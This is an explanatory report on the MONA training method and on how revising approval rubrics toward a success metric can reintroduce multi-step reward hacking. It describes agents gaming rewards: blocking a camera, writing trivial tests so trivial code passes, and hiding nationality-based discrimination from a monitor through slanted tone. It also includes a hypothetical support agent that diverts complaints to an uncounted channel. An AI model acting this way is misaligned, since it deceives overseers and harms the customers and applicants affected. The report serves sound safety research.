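# Retuning approval criteria toward task success in the training of AI agents

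## How approval-based training works and where developers adjust it

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by reward. The system, which researchers call an agent, observes a situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward) that grades the action. The training algorithm then shifts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, toward behaviour that received higher rewards. Developers now use this method to train language models on tasks with many steps, such as writing and running code, operating a computer or answering customers, and they have to decide what the reward should measure. They can grade the result, or they can have an overseer (a person, a team or a second model) give each step an approval score, which grades how useful the step looks before its outcome is known.

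Between training rounds, developers who train an agent on approval scores still find out how well it does its job. If the results disappoint them, they can rewrite the approval criteria and train again. The results then affect the reward indirectly, through the developers' decision.

Approval-based training keeps results out of the reward to guard against reward hacking. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this term for an agent that earns high reward in a way its designer would not want if the designer understood it. This happens when the reward measures something other than what the designer intends. Sycophancy is a familiar case. People tend to rate a chatbot's answer higher when it agrees with them, so a chatbot that learns from ratings learns to agree. This is single-step reward hacking because the chatbot can do it in a single answer.

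In multi-step reward hacking, an agent gets the high reward only by combining two or more steps. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns a point, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, which earns nothing, and then push both boxes into the hole for two points. These hacks are harder to catch than sycophancy because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long sequence can lead the agent into situations that no overseer has seen before.

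### Process and outcome

Process-based supervision trains a system on judgements of how it does the work, without using the results, while outcome-based supervision trains it on measured results. In 2022 Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, described these as two ends of a spectrum and gave the example of a system that advises a business. At the outcome end, developers train a neural network to maximise business returns by making trades, launching products and hiring people, and training favours whatever looks good in hindsight. At the process end, the system imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each one thoroughly. An advisor between the two ends imitates decisions people chose in advance, but uses predicted long-term metrics to pick among several that look about equally good.

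Ought expected most real systems to end up somewhere in the middle, and its search engine example shows how little that takes. The designers define a careful process for judging whether a page is trustworthy and relevant, then use ratings from users to settle a few remaining choices, such as how much weight each feature gets. A developer who keeps a sensible list of criteria and adjusts the weights until customers seem happier is doing much the same thing by hand.

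The term "process supervision" has since shifted in meaning, and David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that it now usually means rewarding each step while still optimising the sum of those rewards. An agent trained this way has an incentive to find steps that look good to the overseer and also lead to a high reward at the end, including in ways the overseer does not understand. Developers therefore need to decide separately what the feedback judges and whether the training algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier steps, because giving feedback only on process does not determine the latter.

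### The MONA objective

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, restricts both. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies, in each state $s_i$,

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left( r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^{2}\, r_{i+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_T\right]\right)$$

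The first term, $r_i$, is the reward for the present action. The term beginning with $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected sum of all rewards from the next step to the last one, $T$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that can make distant rewards count for less. This sum is the source of long-range planning. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, but the sum includes the two points that follow from it, whether or not any human sees the connection.

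MONA removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left( r_i^I + r_i^A \right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To apply this to a language model, the researchers collect whole episodes as usual, split them into one-step episodes, add the approval score to each and run a standard update.

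Such an agent can still carry out long plans. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two kinds of foresight. MONA removes the kind that comes from optimisation but keeps the kind that comes from the reward, where a human thought ahead when scoring the step. An agent with only this second kind learns strategies that made sense to someone in advance. For the same reason, the approval score must not depend on what happened after the action.

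Theorem 3.1 of the paper describes how the change affects the agent's incentives. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity directly. This is the case when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to something the training maximises. When an ordinary agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive over every state $s_i, \ldots, s_T$ and every reward $r_i, \ldots, r_T$. A MONA agent has one only over $r_i^I$, $r_i^A$ and $s_i$, the immediate result of the action. The proof is that MONA training does not maximise later rewards at step $i$, so no path through a later state ends in something it maximises.

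Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer now, because $r_i^A$ remains on the list. The theorem also describes only incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. If the first step of a hack happens to look best to the overseer, training will still reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an optimiser that searches for such steps.

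The theorem takes $r^A$ as given, which is the more important limit for the question of retuning. The diagram covers an agent acting under one fixed set of rewards. It doesn't include the people who wrote the approval criteria or what they had seen when they wrote them. If developers read the results of round one and then revise the criteria for round two, the theorem still holds within round two, and the agent still has no incentive to prepare for later rewards. But it may no longer need that incentive to take preparatory steps, because a step that proved useful later in round one can now earn approval immediately.

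When an agent disappoints, its developers will often have good reason to look at the approval criteria, because the agent's foresight comes from the approval score $r^A$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval score equals the true value of each step under an optimal policy. In the grid experiment, the one-step agent behaved as intended more consistently when its approval scores were less noisy.

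### The test-driven development experiment

The coding experiment in the MONA paper shows most clearly what an agent gains from passing rewards back to earlier steps. In each two-step episode, the agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, first read a programming problem and wrote ten unit tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then wrote the program. The setting stands in for work that overseers can only partly assess, so they rely on the agent to help specify what counts as success.

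A separate, frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model graded the tests. A test earned one point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and nothing otherwise. The score did not depend on whether the tests together covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The program reward counted ten times as much as the test reward, so an agent that optimised the total had far more to gain from writing easy tests than good ones.

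The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Every problem came with ten to twenty held-out tests of known quality, which measured how good the programs were but did not affect the reward. Gemini had already trained heavily on similar problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. They ran ten random seeds with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program flowed back to the step in which the agent wrote its own tests.

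After 300 to 400 training steps both agents were writing better code, though the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. By about 500 steps it was hacking the reward outright. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. It scored higher than the MONA agent on the measured reward and lower on the held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues report both scores as training curves, which show the direction of the difference more clearly than its size.

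Filan asked Lindner why MONA worked here at all. If the grader checks only correctness, the first step rewards ten copies of a trivial test as much as ten good tests. Lindner expected that an agent rewarded only for correctness would keep its initial habit of writing varied tests, because the reward wouldn't push it away from them. He also thought the grader, though told to check correctness, probably favoured fuller tests too, and that this was the main reason for the result. The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

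Both agents faced the same grader, so the contrast between them still comes from passing rewards backwards. But the MONA agent's absolute performance probably depended partly on a preference that nobody had written down. Lindner defends this as realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. The effective criteria in approval-based training can therefore differ from the written ones, even before anybody revises them.

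Single-step hacks persisted under both methods. Some programs listed the expected answer for each test, which the length penalty was meant to discourage. Lindner also described the environments as models of particular failures, built for study, and conceded that nobody would build a real coding agent this way. The preprint *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) provides some independent confirmation of the grid-task result. It used the public code and found the same contrast between ordinary training and MONA.

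In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because it may reduce task success and they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking before it did serious damage. They would try better monitoring first. One of them added, in reply to a comment under the blog post, that there was not much serious reward hacking at the time. The advice depends on those conditions still holding. The paper makes an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and do not trust their monitor to find them.

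### Where developers adjust the signal

According to Farquhar and colleagues, developers usually respond to reward hacking by patching, which means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behaviour. In retuning, developers adjust the same parts of training because a task-success score is too low. They have to guess which change will raise the score, whereas developers who patch already know what behaviour they want to remove. Both happen in the outer loop, the cycle in which developers observe results, alter the training set-up and train again.

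In a hypothetical example, a software company trains an agent to answer support tickets. At each step the agent can look up an account, ask a question, propose a fix, refer the customer elsewhere or close the ticket. Overseers score each step by how useful it looks at that moment. The company judges the agent by a task success metric, the share of tickets that customers do not reopen within seven days. After the first round the agent scores 62%, against a target of 75%.

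The company also has a live chat service, and complaints made there do not count toward the metric. If the agent tells a customer to use the chat for anything further and then closes the ticket, a customer whose problem persists will probably complain in the chat instead of reopening the ticket. This is a multi-step hack because neither step is enough alone. The referral does not close the ticket, and if the agent closes it without the referral, the customer is likely to reopen it.

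Customers now reopen 380 out of 1,000 tickets, and the target allows 250. The agent could meet the target by solving 130 more problems or by moving 130 of the 380 dissatisfied customers, about a third, to the chat. The metric would be 75% in both cases.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the metric would reward the referral because a quiet week followed. Under MONA, the reward depends only on the overseers' judgment of the referral in advance. If they see little use in sending a customer to another channel, the agent has little reason to learn the habit. That protection depends on the separation, the rule that outcome information does not determine approval scores. Outcome information is anything learned from what happened after the agent acted, including the 62%. The people who maintain the scoring have now seen that figure, and they can act on it in three places.

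The first is the approval rubric, the written criteria and weights that overseers use to assign scores. If the team adds a line that credits the agent for pointing customers to further help, $r^A$ itself changes, and every referral in the next round scores higher.

They can also keep the same rubric and choose a different checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Checkpoints from the same run may differ in how often they refer customers to the chat. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the fewest reopened tickets may be selecting for referrals, even though no overseer approved of the referrals and no approval score changed.

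Finally, the team can change the overseers' instructions, which include guidance on reading the rubric, worked examples, and remarks about what good support looks like. For example, if the rubric asks whether a step "helps the customer toward a resolution", a note that overseers have been too hard on referrals would change the scores even though the rubric stays the same.

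## Decide what the approval score may depend on

When the support company adds a line about referrals to its rubric, it changes what its approval scores depend on. Before, the overseers scored a referral by what they expected it to achieve. Now part of the score depends on a figure of 62%. To judge how much this matters, a developer first has to decide which information may affect a step's score, and by what route.

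Approval must not depend on what happened after the action. Within that limit, Farquhar and colleagues let overseers put as much effort as they like into predicting an action's consequences, even commissioning a research project. The limit rules out the convenient shortcut of working backwards from final results to label individual steps.

The researchers also describe six ways to construct approval, some of which break this limit, and rank them roughly from safest to least safe. They expect that the more approval depends on outcomes, the higher the measured reward will be, including reward from hacks, and the harder the agent's strategies will be for people to understand. They argue for this ranking but leave most of the testing to others.

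### Six ways to construct approval

In the most cautious version, the overseer imagines taking over from the agent. For example, after the agent makes a referral in a support ticket, the overseer asks whether they would now be closer to fixing the customer's problem. A step that helps only through a trick the overseer would never use gets no credit. This limits the agent a lot, because it also gets no credit for starting a good plan that the overseer couldn't finish.

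The overseer can instead predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. This lets the overseer approve plans they could not have produced, since people can often recognise such plans as good. Lindner told Filan that he regularly reads students' research proposals that he finds excellent and would not have come up with himself. Farquhar and colleagues expect this approach to be right in many cases, and used it in their main language-model experiments.

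It still excludes good steps when nobody can see their point. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure because he recalled that commentators began to see sense in the move after it was played, though they did not see why it was best. Lindner thought a team of experts debating the move might have approved it.

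An overseer who wants to allow more strategies can delegate the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The overseer then relies on a forecast without knowing all the reasons for it. For example, if traders notice that referred customers rarely reopen their tickets, they will bet on success, and the overseer won't learn from the price that those customers are complaining somewhere else.

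In the interview, Filan and Lindner worked out that such a forecast does harm when the overseer knows that a step leads to a high score but doesn't know that the path there is bad. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward gives the hack no credit, and one who foresees it and understands how it comes about will refuse to approve it. Lindner thought the harmful case unlikely with a person who simply thinks ahead, but he agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

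The next construction replaces prediction with a trial in which the overseer completes the task, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and approval is based on the reward they achieve. This excludes hacks that the overseer would almost never carry out, but not hacks that they complete without noticing. After a referral, an overseer might answer the customer's last question and close the ticket in good faith. The customer then complains in the chat, but the ticket stays closed and the referral gets the credit. An agent trained this way has an incentive to nudge the overseer into finishing its hacks.

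If the agent itself completes the task in the simulator, little protection remains. Its incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning if the simulator is perfect. If the simulator leaves something out, the agent cannot learn to exploit it. For example, an agent trained on a simulated help desk without a chat service would never learn to send customers to chat. Lindner also saw some value in simulating the future, because a person who sees a bad development in advance may object to something they would have accepted once it had happened to them.

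In the extreme case, the overseer lets the whole episode play out in the real environment, observes the final reward and does the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA is then equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has no benefit.

### The Loan Application experiment

Farquhar and colleagues compared approval from a judge with approval from outcomes in an experiment on loan decisions, using data built so that an agent would gain from discriminating. They generated applications for a $5,000 loan, drew each applicant's age, income, gender, education and occupation at random, and set expenses close to income. They labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. After the flips, they made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. Nationality therefore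 matched the label in every case, while cash flow matched it in 70% of cases.

The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarised the factors relevant to the application. It then accepted or rejected the applicant from its summary alone, without access to the original. A decision that matched the label earned 1 and any other decision cost 1. An agent that ignored nationality and went by cash flow could expect at most

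$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

while an agent that got nationality into the summary unnoticed could reach 1.

A frozen copy of the model served as a monitor and rated how far each summary discussed or hinted at nationality. A rating of 0 meant no reference, 5 meant a reader could easily infer the nationality, and 10 meant the summary named it and used it to guide the decision. The researchers subtracted a tenth of the rating from the reward. The monitor read everything the agent wrote, so the agent had nowhere to reason privately.

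The researchers ran five random seeds with each method. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, and the MONA agents scored about 0.4. Both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of a possible 1, so the monitor's ratings did not reveal that only the ordinary agents were discriminating. To check for discrimination, the researchers swapped the nationality in each application, left everything else unchanged, including the correct label, and measured the reward again. The ordinary agents' reward fell steeply, which showed that nationality was causing their decisions. The MONA agents' reward stayed about the same.

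The ordinary agents had hidden it in the tone of the summary. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary called her debt-to-income ratio very low when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English. In other cases the agent made an applicant look doubtful by dwelling on information missing from the application, such as a credit history.

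In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and still encoded it in the tone, which showed how little the monitor had contributed. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, and that this shaped the strategies it tried.

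The task was also easy for MONA. The first step's reward did not encourage the agent to include the facts it would need for its decision. But Lindner explained to Filan that the applications held only five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He would expect worse decisions with long applications and short summaries. He also thought that stronger training on the second step might teach an agent to pick up accidental traces of nationality, even if it was not rewarded for leaving them.

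### Approval from a frozen model

The researchers then changed only the source of approval. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval score. The agent still trained on one step at a time and gained nothing from its own later decision, but the hack came back. The agent learned to write warmer or cooler summaries depending on the applicant's nationality, and the frozen model accepted or rejected applicants based on that tone. Swapping the nationalities again showed that nationality caused the decisions.

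A further test helps to explain why. The researchers gave a frozen model summaries from agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and compared its decisions with the agents' own. Early in training, the agents did little better than the frozen model. Their first hack was to slant the summaries in a way that would sway any ordinary reader, and they learned to decode their own summaries better than the frozen model only later. An agent can therefore get a good result from a frozen reader through slant alone.

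This outcome is compatible with Theorem 3.1, under which the agent still has an incentive to raise its present approval score. Here that score included the result of a later decision. A substitute episode completed by another model was enough to bring the hack back, even though the approval never used the real outcome of the agent's own episode.

### Camera Dropbox and learned overseers

In Camera Dropbox, the grid task with the two boxes, approval includes the flawed reward and still does no harm. The researchers first trained a reference policy on a corrected reward, which gave one point for the first box in the hole and took one away for each further box. They then based the approval for each step on how much of the flawed reward this reference policy would go on to collect. Blocking the camera brought no advantage, because the reference policy would push in only one box whether or not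 the camera was blocked. Much of the safety of this approval comes from the policy that is assumed to act after each step.

They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step, it behaved as intended. Once the horizon was long enough to include both blocking the camera and the extra point, it began to hack. When the researchers added random noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it could still do so without hacking over a range of horizons, which Lindner put at something like five to fifteen steps.

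He also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error, since it rarely happens to favour the first steps of a subtle hack. He worried more about systematic errors. It was an open question whether overseers have a bias that rewards preparation for hacking, and he expected that they usually don't. Retuning gives a reason to expect such a bias, because developers who keep the rubric changes that raise the task success metric will also keep mistakes that raise it.

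In a real project no one can compute the value of a perfectly honest policy, so approval has to come from people or from a model that imitates their judgement. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, made a first attempt at this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He took his figures for ordinary training and exact approval from the original team's released result files and did not rerun the training.

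He built his own overseer from two simple classifiers trained on steps sampled from past episodes. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval score was the difference between them. He tried several versions with different amounts of data and different methods of calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right.

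| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. An agent that nearly always fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, and Heath suggests his classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. He mostly used a single seed and trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or started to hack. The experiment also covers only one small grid.

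Heath's overseer resembles retuning in one respect, because it learned from earlier episodes which steps lead to which outcomes. But one of its two classifiers had learned to recognise hacking, and a developer who retunes toward a metric usually has no labels for hacking. The support company, for example, knows which tickets customers reopened but not which closed tickets left a problem unsolved.

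### Outcomes within a round and across rounds

Retuning can't be assigned to any one of the six constructions, because they describe how a single score is produced, while retuning changes the scores between rounds. In the second round, the company's overseers still score a referral before the customer replies, so the score doesn't depend on that step's own outcome and Theorem 3.1 holds.

Across rounds, however, the outcomes of earlier referrals change what the overseers approve. The more closely the revisions follow those outcomes, the closer the training comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. If a developer makes one broad change after a disappointing round, approval still rests almost entirely on the overseers' predictions. But training comes close to rewarding real outcomes, with a delay, if the developer revises the score of each kind of step after every round based on what that kind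 of step led to.

One could object that all foresight comes from past outcomes. An experienced support manager knows that asking for the exact error message speeds up a repair because she has seen it happen hundreds of times. A rule against learning from results would leave overseers with little foresight.

The objection is right about where foresight comes from, but the manager can also explain how the error message helps, and a colleague can check her explanation without looking at the metric. A developer who finds that customers reopen fewer tickets after a referral knows only that the two are correlated. If he gives this to the overseers as a reason to score referrals higher, they know that the step leads to a good figure but not how. Lindner thought that overseers thinking ahead would seldom know that a step works without knowing how, but a report that breaks down results by type of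 step can leave them in that position after every round.

### When approval follows measured value

Suppose developers refit the approval scores after every round to the value they just measured. Farquhar and colleagues do not consider this case. The derivation below is this report's own, but it builds on two theorems in the appendix of their paper.

Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total measured reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect from state $s$ onward. Theorem C.4 concerns an approval score equal to the expected value, under some expert policy $\pi$, of the state that a step leads to. A MONA agent with this approval chooses in each state the action with the highest

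$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ from then on. According to the theorem, the resulting agent expects at least as much measured reward as the expert from every state. For the researchers this is an advantage, because an agent that merely imitated the expert could do no better than match it. Theorem C.3 covers the case in which the expert is already optimal, and then the MONA agent is optimal too.

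Now replace the expert with the agent from the previous round. If $\pi_k$ is the policy after round $k$, the developers measure its value and set

$$r^A_{k+1}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\pi_k}(s')\right]$$

MONA training then produces

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a Q_{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

The developers evaluate a policy, improve it with one step of foresight, and repeat with the new policy. This is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. By Theorem C.4, the measured value never falls in any state from one round to the next. If it rises in no state, the policy already satisfies the optimality condition used in the proof of Theorem C.3. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many fixed policies, so the increases must end, and they end at an optimum of the measured reward. If a hack earns the most measured reward, the process ends at the hack, even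 though the agent trained myopically in every round.

A simplified version of Camera Dropbox shows how quickly this can happen. The agent first chooses between pushing a box honestly, which earns 1 and ends the episode, and blocking the camera, which earns nothing yet. If it blocks the camera, it can then push in one box and stop for a return of 1, or push in both for a return of 2. For simplicity, pushing in both counts as a single step.

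In the first round, the approval comes from an honest policy, which would stop after one box even with the camera blocked. Blocking the camera therefore leads to a return of 1, no more than the honest push, and the original task's small penalty for each step makes it slightly worse, so the agent learns to push honestly. But if the camera is ever already blocked, the agent takes both boxes, because the second one earns an immediate point.

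The developers now measure the value of this agent and find that states with a blocked camera are worth 2. The table shows the total score for each opening move, which is the immediate reward plus approval, leaving out the step penalty.

| Source of approval | Honest push | Blocking the camera | What the agent learns to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Push honestly, because of the step penalty |
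| Measured value of the first agent | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Block the camera |
| Measured value of the second agent | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Block the camera |

In the second round, the agent blocks the camera without looking ahead, because the approval score already takes later steps into account, and a third round produces no further change.

Farquhar and colleagues tested fixed approval in Camera Dropbox by starting training from a policy that always hacked and using approval from the honest policy. MONA removed the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. If they had instead fitted the approval to the measured value of the hacking starting policy, blocking the camera would have scored highest from the first round and the hack would have stayed.

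Developers rarely follow measured value completely, but a partial adjustment can be enough. Suppose the overseers think blocking the camera is worth $b$, where $b$ is less than 1, and the developers mix this judgement with the measured value of 2, giving the measurement a weight of $\lambda$. Leaving out the step penalty again, blocking beats the honest push when

$$(1-\lambda)\,b + 2\lambda > 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \lambda > \frac{1-b}{2-b}$$

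If the overseers see no use in blocking ($b = 0$), the measurement needs more than half the weight. At $b = 0.5$ it needs more than a third, and at $b = 0.9$ about 9% is enough. The separation is most fragile where a hack's first step looks almost as good as honest work. A polite referral to another support channel, for example, looks quite good.

### The conditions for reaching the hack

The argument depends on accurate estimates of value. Each ticket has several steps but only one result, so the company has to guess which step made the difference. If it guesses badly, retuning may stall or reward something irrelevant. Bad guesses slow the approach to the hack, but they do not steer the agent toward honest work.

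The rubric must also be able to score the hack higher than its alternatives. If overseers in Camera Dropbox could only score how close a box is to the hole, they could not reward pushing a box in front of the camera, whatever weights they chose. A coarse rubric therefore offers some protection, but every criterion that developers add to explain the results better reduces that protection. The company's new line about referrals is such a criterion.

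Finally, the hack has to occur often enough for developers to measure it. Suppose the agent referred customers to the chat in only five of the 1,000 tickets, and one of those customers reopened the ticket. At the general rate of 38%, about two would have done so, and a difference of one ticket could easily be chance. If the agent made 30 referrals and only three of those customers reopened their tickets, a developer would notice, because about eleven would have done so at the general rate.

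Strict approval keeps such hacks rare, which makes them hard to measure. This protection can weaken gradually. If the company gives referrals a little credit for some unrelated reason, the agent will make more of them in the next round, and the next report may contain enough cases to show the pattern.

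## Revise an approval rubric after poor results

In the support company's first report, the agent sent 170 of the 1,000 customers to the live chat, and only 32 of them reopened their tickets. At the general rate of 38%, about 65 would have done so. The developers are 13 points short of their target, and they can easily see that customers sent to the live chat tend to reopen fewer tickets.

The developers can now revise the rubric in two ways. In a repair, they give overseers a reason to score a step differently, one that an overseer would accept before seeing any results. In a fit, they add or reweight a criterion because it predicts the task success metric. A repair and a fit can have the same wording. For example, a line that credits the agent for pointing customers to further help is a repair if the developers wrote it because the chat staff can issue refunds and the agent can't, but a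 fit if they wrote it because referred customers rarely reopen their tickets.

Ought imagined a similar check inside an AI system built from many small components. One component proposes changing weights only because doing so improves a metric. Another rejects the proposal because every component must keep a role that makes sense apart from the overall goal. Ought expected components to lose their separate meanings soon after developers began tuning them to an overall metric. The same can happen to a rubric. If developers keep raising the weight on "points the customer to further help" because the metric rises with it, the criterion ends up measuring whether the customer will stay away.

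### The steps of a revision

The developers first collect failures, usually by using the metric to select them. If they collect only reopened tickets, they miss every customer who gave up on the ticket and complained in the chat, so they will fix only the problems the metric can detect. They can instead sample tickets at random and have someone read them without knowing which ones customers reopened. This takes little extra work, because about 38 of every 100 sampled tickets will be failures by the metric anyway, and the reader may find bad work among the other 62.

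Next they look for the cause. If the bad step already scored badly, the agent has failed to learn and the rubric is not at fault. Otherwise, either the overseers misapplied the rubric or the rubric omits something that matters, and only an omission calls for a new criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these two problems apart. The researchers had three strong models rescore an agent's answers under the same rubric the training judge used, which exposed the judge's mistakes. They then had strong models compare answers without any rubric, which exposed what the rubric left out. The company could have its most experienced overseers make the same two checks.

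Hindsight can bias the diagnosis. A reader who knows that the customer came back will look for a fault and usually find one, so she should mark the weak steps before she learns how the ticket ended. Success rates for each type of step are even riskier because they come without any explanation.

The developers then propose a change. To justify it as a repair, they write down how the step helps the customer, without mentioning the metric, and ask an overseer who has not seen the results whether she agrees. This check requires no further outcome information. Weights are harder to justify. Developers can explain why asking for the error message deserves credit, but they can rarely explain why it deserves three points instead of two. If they try several weights and keep the one with the best metric, they have fitted the rubric to the metric, even if every criterion in it is sound.

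Much of the testing can happen before anyone retrains the agent. Overseers rescore recorded steps with the new rubric, and the developers check that scores changed only where they should have. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a strict version of this for agents that use tools. Its designers test a reward against counterexamples before using it, check every repair against all the cases they have accumulated, and then freeze the reward while it is in use. For the company, such a test would keep outcomes out of the rubric only if overseers had judged for themselves what the old cases should score. If those scores came from whether the customer reopened the ticket, a rubric would pass by agreeing with that metric.

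The developers can also test a change by retraining the agent and measuring its task success. This lets the most outcome information into the rubric, especially if the measurement also decides whether they adopt the change. Suppose overseers suggest ten changes, all with good reasons, and the developers keep the three that raise the metric most. Each of the three is a repair on its own, but selecting by the metric favours any change that happens to hide failures. To avoid this, the developers have to adopt or reject each change based on the reason for it, and use the metric only to decide whether to keep looking for problems. They will then sometimes keep a change that lowers the metric. A sharp fall is still a good reason to re-examine the diagnosis, since the overseers may have misunderstood how the step works.

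### The referral line, worked through

The company's figures show how large a gain a fit can produce. Among the 170 referred tickets, 81% stayed closed. Among the other 830, 58% did. If $q$ is the share of tickets that the agent refers, the metric is

$$0.81\,q + 0.58\,(1-q) = 0.58 + 0.23\,q$$

With $q = 0.17$, this gives the 62% in the first report. If the developers now reward referrals and the agent's referral rate rises to 70%, the metric rises to about 74%, one point below the target.

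If the agent solves 58% of problems whether or not it makes a referral, and every customer with an unsolved problem either reopens the ticket or complains in the chat, the full results are as follows.

| Out of 1,000 tickets | First round | After the new line |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the chat | 170 | 700 |
| Not reopened | 619 | 741 |
| Problems solved | 580 | 580 |
| Unsolved, but not reopened | 39 | 161 |

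The agent solves the same number of problems as before, but the company now records 122 more successes, all from customers who took an unsolved problem to the chat.

The developers could notice in their own data that the success rate within each group hasn't changed, at 81% and 58%, so the whole gain comes from moving tickets from one group to the other. This is odd, but the same pattern would appear if the chat staff really did solve problems that the agent couldn't. To find out, the company has to ask the customers. If it phones 100 of those it referred, about 58 will report a solved problem if the referral achieves nothing, and about 81 if every closed ticket reflects a real solution. The answers are outcome information too, but the company can use them to judge its metric without using them to score any step.

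For comparison, suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of tickets and finds that the agent often proposes a fix before asking which version of the software the customer has. Overseers agree at once that it should ask first. They add the criterion, and the agent solves 63% of problems instead of 58%. With referrals still at 17%, the metric rises to about 66%. This repair helps 50 more customers in every thousand but raises the metric by less than five points, compared with the twelve points gained from the fit, which helped nobody.

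Small side effects can matter in the same way. A change that happens to produce ten more referrals per hundred tickets raises the metric by 2.3 points, while one that solves two more problems per hundred raises it by about 1.8. Developers who choose between well-argued changes by their effect on the metric will prefer the first, although nobody set out to reward referrals. Repeating this over many rounds amounts to a slow, noisy version of the policy iteration described earlier.

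### Failures that teach a causal fact

Repair is harder to distinguish from fit when overseers learn something true from a failure. Suppose the agent often tells customers to reinstall the program, and overseers score this well because it fixes most crashes. Many of these customers reopen their tickets. A developer reads the tickets and discovers that reinstalling deletes the customer's saved settings, which nobody on the team knew.

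The overseers learned from outcomes that reinstalling the program erases its settings, and they would not have thought of this in advance. The change to the rubric is still a repair, because a colleague can confirm the reason for it without figures on reopened tickets. She can reinstall the program on a test machine, watch the settings disappear and agree that the agent should back them up first. An overseer "would accept a reason in advance" if she would accept it after checking the explanation by some means other than the metric. Although the failure led the developers to the problem, they based the new score on how the software behaves.

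A true causal fact can also lead to a fit. The company could refer half of its customers at random and confirm that referrals reduce reopened tickets from 42% to 19%. This would rule out the possibility that the agent merely refers easier cases, but the revision would still be a fit because the experiment only establishes an effect on the metric. Reopened tickets fall because customers with unsolved problems complain in the chat, where nobody counts the complaints, and no overseer would give credit for that.

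Much therefore depends on how complete the explanation is. A developer who wants the referral line can say that customers feel looked after when they know where to turn, and an overseer might well accept that. People are good at finding reasons for a decision they already want to make, and a metric that has just gone up gives them a motive. One safeguard is to ask what else would be true if the explanation were right, because overseers can check little if it predicts only the metric. If customers feel looked after, they should say so on the phone, and more of them should report that their problem is gone.

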